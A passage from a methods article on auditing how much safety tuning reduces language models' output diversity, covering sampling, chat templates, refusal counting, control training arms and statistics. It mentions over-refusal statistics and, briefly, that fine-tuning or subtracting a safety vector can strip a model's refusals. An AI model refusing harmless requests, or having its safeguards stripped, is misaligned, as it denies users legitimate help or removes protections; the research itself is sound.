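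The main measurement should use a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit, because these settings sample from the distribution that training produced. Some samples will be incoherent, especially from the base model, so the auditor has to filter out unacceptable ones. A second measurement at the settings people normally use shows how much variety users see.

The number of samples per prompt must also match across models, and it limits what an auditor can conclude about rare responses. A response with a probability of 5% has only a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, so its absence from one model's sample does not mean that the model has lost it.

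All models need the same limit on output length, and it should be high enough for nearly every response to finish. Karouzos and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. To reduce the effect of length, an auditor can score only the first hundred words of every response, or use tasks that restrict length. Karouzos and colleagues included summarization partly for this reason.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reduces diversity, Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it in Olmo 3's reasoning models by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. Answers became no more varied on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 32% on HumanEval. Stories were a partial exception. Their embedding distance rose by 0.046, but the gap to the base model was 0.34. The diversity loss in these models therefore seems to come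 from training rather than the reasoning step. Auditors should still keep the reasoning mode constant, because it changes how many answers pass a quality filter.

The system prompt, a text that a developer places before the conversation, can have effects similar to those of safety tuning. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested instructions such as "Prioritize preventing harm over completing the task" and found that system prompts changed how readily models refuse more than how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An auditor who gave such a prompt to only one of the models being compared would mistake its effect for an effect of training.

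This can happen by accident because some models' chat software inserts a system prompt automatically. The standard format for Qwen models adds one describing the model as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, while the standard Llama format in the same experiment added none.

### How chat templates reduce diversity

That experiment comes from *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025). A chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply and label who is speaking. These markers appear throughout a chat model's fine-tuning data, but usually not in a base model's training data.

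Yun and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. Six of the nine tasks covered everyday knowledge and story completion, with 512 prompts per dataset and 10 responses per prompt. For the other three, the models produced 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations, and the researchers measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

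The instruction without a template gave higher diversity in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. The gap was largest on story completion, as embedding distances on two of the story datasets show.

| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, no template | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
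| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

On ROCStory, the template lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.25 without any change to the models' weights. A difference that large could easily obscure the effect that an audit of safety tuning is trying to measure.

The researchers also tried formats between the two extremes, but replacing the special markers with meaningless ones recovered little diversity, as did keeping only plain labels for the user and the assistant. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. With the template in place, asking one model to be creative raised its score on WritingPrompts only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction.

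The reason dropping the template increases diversity is less clear. The template may itself restrict the output, or it may cue behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning, so that a bare instruction brings back some of the base model's behaviour. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions without any template, which helps to separate these explanations. If only the template mattered, this model should be as varied as a template-trained model given a bare instruction. On WritingPrompts it nearly was, scoring 0.53 against 0.55. On ROCStory it scored 0.40, closer to the template-trained model's score with its template (0.36) than without it (0.47). So part of the gain from dropping the template probably comes from giving a model input unlike its training data.

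Removing the template also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where the template-trained model solved 39% of problems with its template and 24% without it. Yun and colleagues did not filter the responses for quality before computing diversity, so some of the added variety may come from bad responses. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found lower diversity with the template, but there the template lowered quality as well. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also offered a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The evidence that templates reduce diversity seems solid, but their effect on quality probably depends on the task.

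### Prompting a base model fairly

An auditor cannot rely on the chat template to prompt the base model, which may never have learned what the template's markers mean. Plain instructions are not much more reliable. *BARE* (2025), a study of synthetic data, reports that base models struggle with complex instructions and that flaws in their output affect the diversity score. A base model that strays from the task will look varied because of its errors.

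One solution is to rewrite the request as text the base model can continue. For multiple-choice tests, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave base models a statement to complete and asked instruction-tuned models a direct question, using their chat template where they had one. All models received the same system text. Each model then works in a familiar format, but differences in diversity may reflect the format as well as the training. Adding example answers to the base model's prompt keeps it on task, but the examples also narrow its output, as Lake and colleagues found with Llama 2.

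The best design is probably to run the tuned models twice, once with their template and once on the same unfinished text as the base model. In an invented example, the base model scores 0.50 for diversity. With templates, the chat model scores 0.28 and the model without safety tuning scores 0.30, so safety tuning accounts for 0.02/0.22, or 9%, of the total loss. When all three models continue the same text, the two tuned models score 0.40 and 0.42, and the share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Safety tuning removes 0.02 in both runs, but its share more than doubles because the template no longer adds to the total loss.

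An auditor should therefore report the absolute difference between the two tuned models along with the share. That difference doesn't depend on the base model, and both tuned models can use the template they were trained with.

### Why a deployed product is a poor test subject

A company can add a hidden system prompt to its chat product, block some requests before they reach the model, replace some of the model's answers, or send sensitive questions to a different model. An outside auditor sees only the final text, so they may not be able to tell whether fifty identical refusals come from safety tuning or from a filter that returns one fixed message.

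Hidden prompts can also change how a model words its refusals. One instruction in the system-prompt study told models to refuse "clearly and briefly", which would make refusals more alike without further training. Other versions told them to answer harmless questions about harmful material, or to ask for clarification when the user's intent was unclear.

Samples from a product can support a claim about that product, for example that its stories vary less than they did a year ago. To attribute the change to training, an auditor needs the model's weights, or at least access to the model with a known system prompt and no filters.

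### Why refusals need a separate count

In the earlier example of stock refusals, a model that refused half the time looked more diverse than it was. The size and direction of this distortion depend on how often the model refuses. Suppose each sample has a probability r of being a refusal, and all refusals are identical. Let d be the average distance between two real answers, and e the distance between an answer and a refusal. Two random samples are both answers with probability (1 − r)², and one of each with probability 2r(1 − r). Two refusals have a distance of zero, so the expected pairwise distance is

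D = (1 − r)² · d + 2r(1 − r) · e

A refusal has little in common with a real answer, so e is usually much larger than d. With d = 0.20 and e = 0.80, the results are:

| Share of refusals (r) | Expected distance (D) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.384 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0 |

The score nearly doubles when the model refuses 20% of the time and peaks at 0.457 when it refuses 43% of the time. It falls below its starting value only when the refusal rate exceeds 86%.

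The same effect can hide a real loss of diversity. If safety tuning halves the distance between answers, from 0.20 to 0.10, and also makes the model refuse a fifth of the time, the combined score is 0.32. The auditor would report a 60% gain in diversity and attribute a negative share of the diversity loss to safety tuning.

A model can refuse a prompt in one sample and answer it in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four chat models 876 harmful prompts and sampled each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed labels rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1, so changing the temperature alone can alter the mixture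 that a diversity score measures. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Mixed labels may be more or less common on harmless prompts, which Larsen did not test.

Refusal labels are uncertain. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89% of labels, and the share of prompts whose labels changed for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with one judge and 27% with the other. *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of search agents, describes a reply that offered safe alternatives for achieving a visual effect. It was labelled a refusal under the OR-Bench judging instructions, though the researchers considered it arguably informative and helpful. *Beyond Over-Refusal* separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. An audit should do the same, and a person should check a sample of the partial cases.

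Measuring diversity among answers, excluding refusals, requires at least two answers per prompt. A model that refuses 90% of the time will give that many in 16 samples slightly less than half the time. Dropping prompts with too few answers removes those where safety tuning had its strongest effect, so reporting only the diversity of answers would understate the spillover. A model that always refuses a harmless prompt has lost every acceptable answer to it, and the refusal rate records this loss.

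### Neutral and steered prompts

A neutral prompt, such as a request for a story or an opinion, shows what a model does by default but not whether it can still do something else. A steered prompt asks for a particular kind of response, such as a story with a bleak ending or an argument for one side.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one viewpoint causes what they call default collapse, where its answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. They also tested whether it reduces steerability, the model's ability to take a requested perspective. They trained on cultural values rather than safety, so their results show what one-sided training can do, but not what safety tuning does.

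One study used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve runs per setup. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

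Each test question appeared in three forms. In the neutral form, the model was asked what it would do. In the steered form, it was given a principle and told to follow it, and a question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. In the recognition form, the model was asked which answer matched a stated principle, but wasn't asked to adopt it. This helps distinguish a model that can't identify the requested view from one that can but doesn't give it.

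The researchers applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. At least GPT-4.1 mini was already a chat model when the experiment began. The Llama results for SFT are the most detailed. Free-text scores run from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 means full agreement with the trained or requested view.

| Llama-3.1, average of twelve runs | Start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
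|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions answered with the trained view | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both views recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text, neutral | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text, steered | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Under SFT, models chose the trained answer by default on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to disappear. It was still 27% after 48 updates and fell to 0.7% after 1,314. The losses were about as large on work and family questions, which the models had never seen in training.

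The models lost much less steerability in free text than on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked for the view opposite to the trained one, the free-text score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so on average the models still argued for the requested side. In an audit that used only multiple-choice questions, the ability would have seemed to have almost vanished.

The two effects also responded differently to training strength under DPO. Default collapse was nearly complete at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest and fell below 25% at the strongest. Testing with only a neutral prompt would not have distinguished these models.

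For RLHF, the strength of training depends on β, which here is the inverse of the β in Ouyang and colleagues' formula, so a larger value means a weaker KL penalty. The trained view made up 52% of neutral answers at β = 5 and 92% at β = 1,000. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster at higher β. In free text, it fell with longer training at every β, and the models under the weakest training pressure were among the least steerable by the end. The multiple-choice measurement may explain part of this discrepancy, since at β = 10 the trained models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters.

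Collapse occurred even when the preference data were not unanimous. At β = 1,000, reward models trained with 25% of labels favouring the other side gave a default collapse of 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% favouring the other side, default collapse was still 70%.

Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognize which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the collapsed Llama models further, using only recognition questions. Steerability returned to 95%, while the trained view still accounted for 90% of neutral answers. One-sided training had evidently not erased the knowledge needed to express the other view.

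This does not prove that poor recognition caused the loss. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may have transferred a skill from one format to the other. In a second experiment, on survey questions from the Pew Research Center, one-sided SFT on political questions lowered steerability from 46% to 31% even though it raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%. Each configuration had only one run, so the study gives no estimate of how much results vary by chance.

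An audit of safety tuning can adapt the design. For a story prompt, the auditor could collect the kinds of ending that the base model produces, then ask each tuned model to write each kind. If the chat model never writes a bleak ending unless asked, but writes a good one on request, its default has changed but it has kept the ability. If it fails on request while the model without safety tuning succeeds, safety tuning has either removed the ability or made the model refuse to use it. The separate count of refusals helps to tell which.

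## Building control models and computing the safety share

To measure how much safety tuning reduced a model's diversity, an auditor needs a second model that went through the same training without the safety tuning. Developers seldom release one, so the auditor usually has to train it. The rest of the training has to match closely, because the effect of safety tuning may be no larger than that of a slightly longer training run.

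### Five training arms

A full audit uses five versions of the same base model, each trained differently. Experimenters call these versions arms, as in a clinical trial.

| Arm | Training after pretraining | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | The diversity before any loss |
| General | General examples | The control model for the safety share |
| Safety | Safety examples | The effect of safety tuning on its own |
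| General + safety | Both | A stand-in for the deployed chat model |
| General + placebo | General examples and placebo data | The effect of adding data with the form of safety data but not its content |

Apart from the placebo arm, this is a factorial design, in which each of two treatments appears both with and without the other. It can detect effects that depend on the combination. For example, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which tests how closely language models resemble brain activity, tried two ways of scrambling the training text. Neither detectably lowered the score on its own, but models trained with both had the lowest score.

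Placebo data is a set of non-safety examples that match the safety examples in number, length and uniformity. An audit needs it because safety data is unusual in form as well as content. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies to 2,000 provocative prompts, and most of the replies were refusals. Both example replies in the paper contain the phrase "as an AI language model". An experiment with one fixed string suggests that a few thousand near-identical replies might reduce a model's diversity whatever their topic.

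If the safety data consists of 2,000 refusals of about 50 words, an auditor might collect 2,000 requests to identify the language of a sentence and answer each in about 50 words with the same polite formula. The auditor can apply the audit's diversity measures to both sets of training text to check that the placebo replies are as uniform as the refusals.

Shuffling is an easier way to make a placebo, but it doesn't suit refusals. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small code models learn to repair their errors, compared training on 1,964 real examples with training on the same number of examples that paired tasks with the wrong errors. Shuffling works when an answer has to fit its prompt. A refusal fits almost any harmful request, so a shuffled set of refusals would still be safety data. Pairing the refusals with harmless requests would be worse, since it would teach the model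 to refuse harmless requests.

Who writes the replies also matters. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from two sources. Attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time after training on self-generated answers and 26.2% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If one model writes the refusals and another writes the placebo replies, the comparison mixes the effects of safety content and writer.

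The replies should not come from a safety-tuned version of the model under audit, though, because they can carry traces of the training of the model that wrote them. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,664 single-word answers from a copy of the same model that had extra training in coding. Neither the words nor the prompts had anything to do with code, but the small model then solved 51.2% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 45.9% for a control trained on the same words paired with different prompts. The researchers had picked prompts for which the original model gave two words almost equal probability, so ordinary placebo text would probably carry weaker traces. Still, it seems safest to have a model from another family write both sets of replies.

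In preference tuning, a different set of labels can serve as the placebo. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had compared responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained two models with DPO from the same SFT checkpoint, one on the helpfulness labels and one on the harmlessness labels. Both models' prompts and responses came from the same source. An auditor could add a placebo arm whose labels consistently reward a trait unrelated to safety, such as a formal greeting. Random labels would be a weaker placebo because they don't push the model in any consistent direction.

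### What to match

Suppose the audited model was trained on 20,000 general examples and 2,000 safety examples. The auditor could train the control on the 20,000 general examples alone, or replace the safety examples with another 2,000 general ones to keep the total at 22,000. If the auditor only leaves the safety examples out, the audited model has had 10% more training than the control, and any effect of the extra steps on diversity is attributed to safety tuning. If the auditor substitutes general examples, the control may lose some diversity to the extra general fine-tuning, which makes the loss from safety tuning look smaller than it was.

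The safety share uses the control trained without the safety examples, since it measures what would happen if developers dropped safety tuning and kept everything else. The placebo arm has the same 20,000 general examples as the audited model and the same total number of examples, so it shows how much of the difference comes from the additional training.

Studies that vary the proportion of safety data often change the total amount of data as well. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept 4,000 safety examples and raised the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000. Safety examples fell from half of the dataset to a sixth, while the dataset tripled. A change in diversity across those models could come from the lower proportion of safety data or from the larger dataset.

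Removing training data can also affect a model regardless of which examples are removed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed examples that seemed to weaken a model's safety and compared the result with random removal. For the Qwen model, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 37.2 to 46.1 after targeted removal and to 45.2 after random removal. The baseline score had an uncertainty of ±7.4, so much of the gain may have been noise. On one type of attack, only targeted removal helped. Without the random-removal comparison, a reader would have credited both improvements to the choice of examples.

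#### Tokens, steps and checkpoints

Refusals are short, so counting examples can overstate how much safety training a model received. *Puro-2B* (2026) counts only the tokens that the model is trained to produce. By that count, safety data made up 8.22 million of the 82.25 million tokens in its fine-tuning mix, or 10%. An audit should report both the example count and the token count.

The way the training software averages errors can considerably change the weight of short replies. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for post-training, describes the problem. If a batch contains a refusal of 20 tokens and an essay of 400, averaging over all 420 tokens gives the refusal about 5% of the weight. Processing the two texts separately and then averaging the results gives it half. The same data can therefore deliver ten times as much safety training on one setup as on another, so every arm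 should use the same batch sizes and averaging method.

The arms also need the same learning rate, number of passes through the data, and rule for choosing a checkpoint. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models every 50 steps and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out examples. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it lets each arm stop at a different point. Fixing the final step in advance, as *Puro-2B* does, removes this difference.

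The safety arm has only 2,000 examples, so it can't match the combined arm in both training steps and passes over the data. Matching steps would repeat each example eleven times as often, while matching passes would leave the safety arm with one eleventh as many steps. Matching passes is probably better because each refusal is then repeated as often as it would be in the real pipeline.

#### Stage order and hidden safety data

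Safety tuning may have a different effect early in a pipeline than at the end. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) applied DPO for safety and for helpfulness in different orders. One reason to care about the order is that the effects of safety training may persist through later helpfulness training, as the title suggests. An auditor who adds safety data after all the general fine-tuning does not reproduce a pipeline that mixed it in from the start.

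For a pipeline with several stages, the auditor has to remove the safety examples from every stage and rerun everything that follows, because reusing data from later stages can reintroduce the safety tuning. In Tulu 3, for example, the SFT model wrote some of the responses in the preference data. If an auditor retrained the SFT model without safety examples but kept that preference data, the control would still learn from a safety-tuned model's responses.

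General data can also contain unintended safety tuning. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, pick up some of ChatGPT's guardrails. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, avoided this by using versions of two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with the safety-related questions removed. They also cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 examples, so that dataset size could not explain a difference between the two.

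To check whether the fine-tuning process itself caused damage, Fraser and colleagues also trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. It became much less harmful than models trained on the original answers. A similar control could help in a diversity audit, provided the model writes its answers at temperature 1. At a lower temperature, the training data would already be less diverse than the model's own distribution.

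#### Distance from the base model

Two arms with the same settings can still end up at different distances from the base model, which an auditor can measure as the average KL divergence on harmless prompts. Comparing only checkpoints at equal distances accounts for the fact that a model that has moved further has had more opportunity to lose diversity, but it can also hide the effect that the audit is supposed to measure. The distance is partly a result of the safety tuning, so if safety data reduces diversity by pushing the model further from the base, matching on distance hides that loss.

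The main comparison should therefore match the training inputs and let the distance vary. As a second analysis, the auditor can save checkpoints throughout each run and plot diversity against distance. If the general and combined arms follow the same curve, the safety data seems to act like additional general fine-tuning. If the combined arm lies below the curve, the safety data reduces diversity more for the same amount of change.

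### Four designs to borrow from

Four safety studies make comparisons close to the one an audit needs, but none lists output diversity among its main measures. An audit can therefore use their designs, but they provide no estimate of the safety share.

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions, then repeated the training with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples added. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples was enough to make the models substantially less harmful, with little change on standard benchmarks. With 2,000, the smaller LLaMA model responded with needless caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

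These graded amounts would be valuable in a diversity audit. If diversity fell steadily as safety examples were added, that would be stronger evidence of a causal effect than a single comparison could provide, and an auditor could see whether diversity starts to fall before or after the model becomes safe. The design needs a placebo arm at each amount, because the safety examples enlarge the training set by up to 10%. It also needs new samples, because Bianchi and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.1 with beam search, which looks for high-probability responses and would suppress most of the variety an audit is meant to measure. They used LoRA on two GPUs and released their data, so a small team could repeat the experiment.

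*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) uses training mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, which contain 60,000, 35,457 and 5,457 examples respectively. The 15% mixture has about half as many general examples as the 0% mixture, so a difference between the models trained on them could come from adding safety data or from halving the general data. Training also started from an instruction-tuned model, so an auditor would need the base model to compute the total diversity loss.

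An audit can follow this study in trying each mixture with several methods and starting points. With 15% safety data, judges preferred the model trained with SFT and then DPO to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 48% without the SFT step. A safety share from one pipeline may therefore not apply to another, even when the data are the same.

OpenAI ran the most tightly controlled comparison of the four. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and remaining post-training data. One learned to refuse harmful requests. The other learned to give as much help as the safety policy allows, including safe alternatives when it has to decline. In reinforcement learning, its reward was

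r = h · s

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. An unhelpful refusal earns little even if it is perfectly safe, so the model has a reason to fit its reply to the request. That might make its answers to harmful prompts more varied than a stock refusal, but the study does not test this.

The experiment has no arm without safety training, so it can show whether one kind of safety training reduces diversity more than another, but not how much either reduces it in total. Each model gave four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts, and the researchers graded every response separately. They could also have measured diversity by comparing the four responses with each other, which would have required no further training. The prompts all concerned safety topics, so measuring spillover on ordinary creative requests would still have required new samples.

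A helpful-only model looks like the missing control. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes one that OpenAI made from GPT-4o. The company removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, as an audit requires, but then also used a reward model to train the model to answer every request. This makes it an imperfect control, because it differs from ordinary GPT-4o in both the data removed and the training added.

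If the extra training narrowed the helpful-only model, a comparison with GPT-4o would understate the diversity that safety tuning removed. If the extra training taught the model to give answers that a control without that training would have avoided, the comparison might overstate the loss. Distinguishing these cases requires a third version that stopped after the filtering. The helpfulness arm in Liang and colleagues' study may have a similar problem. Its preference data includes harmful requests, so it may learn to comply with them instead of just not learning to refuse.

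A model trained without safety data may still refuse some requests. Wang and colleagues mention a helpful-only version of o3-mini that was trained this way and still refused in some domains. An auditor should therefore measure the control's refusals.

### A worked decomposition

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an auditor samples all five arms on the same harmless, open-ended prompts, removes refusals and unacceptable responses, and obtains these average embedding distances:

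| Arm | Embedding distance | Loss from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.32 | 0 |
| General | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Safety | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| General + safety | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| General + placebo | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The total loss is 0.32 − 0.15 = 0.17. Leaving safety tuning out of the full pipeline restores 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03, so the safety share is 0.03/0.17, or 18%.

Adding placebo data to general fine-tuning reduces diversity by 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02. Two thirds of the loss from safety tuning therefore also occurs with examples unrelated to safety. The remaining 0.01, or 6% of the total loss, depends on the safety content.

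The 18% is still the right figure for the effect of deleting the safety data, but the placebo result is more useful for fixing the problem. It suggests that the developer might recover some of the 0.02 by writing fewer or more varied refusals, without giving up safety. Because the placebo matched the refusals in number, length and uniformity at once, it can't show which of these caused the loss. A second placebo with varied replies would help to separate them.

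#### The interaction

If general fine-tuning and safety tuning acted independently, their separate losses would add up to 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. The combined loss is 0.17, and the difference is the interaction:

I = (D_base − D_both) − (D_base − D_general) − (D_base − D_safety) = 0.17 − 0.14 − 0.04 = −0.01

The negative sign means that the two losses overlap slightly, as they did in the earlier example of a base model with 10 answers.

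The overlap appears only when losses are measured by subtraction. In proportional terms, general fine-tuning alone leaves 56% of the base model's diversity and safety tuning alone leaves 88%. If these proportions multiplied, the combined arm would score 0.1575. It scores 0.15, so on this scale the two kinds of training together remove slightly more diversity than their separate effects predict. An interaction this small is weak evidence about how the training works.

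#### The order-averaged share

The interaction also means that the two shares do not add up to 100%. Leaving out safety tuning restores 18% of the lost diversity. Leaving out general fine-tuning restores 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13, or 76%. The remaining 6% is the overlap, which either kind of training would have caused without the other.

To divide the whole loss, an auditor can average over the two orders in which one might count the effects. Safety tuning costs 0.04 if it is counted first and 0.03 if it is counted after general fine-tuning:

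order-averaged safety share = ½ · (0.04 + 0.03) / 0.17 = 0.035/0.17 = 21%

The same calculation gives general fine-tuning (0.14 + 0.13)/2 = 0.135, or 79%. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The "order" here is the order of counting, not the order of the training stages.

The order-averaged share is useful for a chart that has to account for the whole loss, but the 18% remains the relevant figure for decisions about a deployed model.

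### Separating an effect from noise

The differences in this example are as small as 0.01, so the auditor has to know how much they would vary by chance.

Some prompts lead to more varied responses than others, whichever model answers them. The auditor should therefore subtract one arm's score from the other's on each prompt, then average the differences. Suppose each arm's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, and the two arms' scores correlate at 0.8. With 200 prompts, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.010 to 0.0045, so only the paired comparison has much chance of detecting an effect of 0.01.

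The 120 pairwise distances among sixteen responses to one prompt aren't independent, since each response appears in 15 of them. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts accounts for this dependence. The auditor draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all the responses that every arm gave to each prompt drawn, and recomputes the diversity scores and the safety share. The auditor repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

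Resampling individual responses instead would bias the diversity score downward, because the same response can be drawn twice and its distance from itself is zero. With 16 responses, this alone would lower the expected distance by one sixteenth.

The interval for the share can be very wide even when the interval for the absolute loss is narrow. If the chat model is almost as diverse as the base model, the total loss is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small changes. In that case the auditor should report only the absolute loss.

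#### Training seeds

Resampling prompts shows how certain the auditor can be about these particular models, but not whether another training run on the same data would give the same answer. The random seed controls details of a run such as the order of the examples. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another, with nothing else changed. In the Tulu 3 report, average benchmark scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of the largest model, but only from 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs of a smaller one.

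Those scores measure safety and skill, not diversity, so an auditor has to measure how much diversity varies between seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.014. That is larger than the content effect in the worked example and about half the whole effect of safety tuning. The auditor would need eight runs per arm to reduce the standard error to 0.005. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from variation between training runs.

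Zhang and colleagues give a good example of how to do this analysis. They trained four pairs of models and resampled both the seeds and the test problems, finding an average gain of 5.3 percentage points with a wide 95% interval of 1.2 to 9.6. They also built five training sets and trained three pairs of models on each, and the real data did better than the control in all fifteen comparisons. An auditor should likewise draw more than one set of safety and placebo examples where possible, since a result might depend on one unusual batch of refusals. With only three or four seeds, resampling tends to make the interval too narrow, so the auditor should also report the result of every run.

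Many existing studies fall short of this. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, varied the proportion of general data in six steps, with one run per step, and tested each run on samples of only 16 and 34. According to the report, the change of direction at the last step may be noise.

#### Claiming that there is no effect

Failing to find a difference between arms does not show that they are equal. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* reports that replacing the content words in the training text changed a score from 0.107 to 0.115. The change was not statistically significant with three seeds, and the paper cautions that such a result "is not an equivalence test".

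To claim that safety tuning has no meaningful effect, the auditor has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, which is called the equivalence margin. The usual test, at the 5% level, requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the content effect is estimated at 0.01, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.022. The interval includes zero, so the auditor has not shown that safety content reduces diversity. It also extends beyond 0.01, so the auditor has not shown that the effect is negligible, and the audit needs more runs.

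There is no standard margin for embedding distance. One reasonable way to set one is to lower the sampling temperature in small steps until readers notice that a set of stories has become less varied, then use the corresponding drop in the score as the margin. A margin chosen after seeing the results is close to worthless, because the auditor can always find one that gives the preferred answer.

### What each level of access allows

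| Access | What the auditor can do | Strongest supportable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, training data, code and enough computing power | Train all the arms several times | How much of the loss safety tuning caused, and how much depends on its content |
| Checkpoints from several stages | Measure each stage and continue training from it | The total loss, the stage where it occurred, and the effect of adding particular safety data |
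| The finished model | Sample it under controlled prompts | How varied the model is now, and how often it refuses |

An auditor can measure a particular model's safety share only by fully retraining the model. This is expensive for large models, so the auditor may have to run most of the arms on a smaller model from the same family. The resulting share is solid evidence about the recipe at that size and suggestive evidence about the large model. With one or two full-scale runs, the auditor can at least check whether the difference between the general and combined arms has the same sign in the large model.

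With released checkpoints, an auditor can see where diversity fell, as Karouzos and colleagues did for Olmo 3, but not whether safety tuning caused the fall. To test causation, the auditor can take a checkpoint from before most of the safety tuning and train it with safety, placebo or additional general data. This measures the causal effect of the auditor's safety data, not the developer's. Comparing a Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint with an average control run would also mix the effect of the data with the effect of selection, because the developers kept the best of several SFT runs at each size.

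A pair of checkpoints that differ only in safety tuning would be nearly as good as retraining, if the developer documented how it made them. Some image models come close to this because their safety component can be detached. For language models, the documentation must be detailed enough to show extra steps like the one in helpful-only GPT-4o.

Someone with only a finished model might try to make a control by fine-tuning it until it stops refusing. This isn't difficult, since Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data substantially increased harmful answers in every combination of model and dataset they tested. But the resulting model has had both its original safety tuning and another round of general fine-tuning, and either could have reduced its diversity. Liang and colleagues subtracted the weights of a model trained to prefer harmful responses from those of a model trained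 to prefer harmless ones, then added the difference to a third model to make it safer. An auditor could instead try subtracting such a difference from the finished model, but would need to check the result against a model that never had the safety tuning before using it as a control.

Without the weights, the auditor can't run even these experiments. The auditor can still measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, compare its answers with human ones, and test whether it can produce a requested viewpoint or plot. These results may reveal a serious lack of variety, but they can't show whether it comes from safety tuning, general fine-tuning, or a narrow base model.

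## How much diversity general fine-tuning removes

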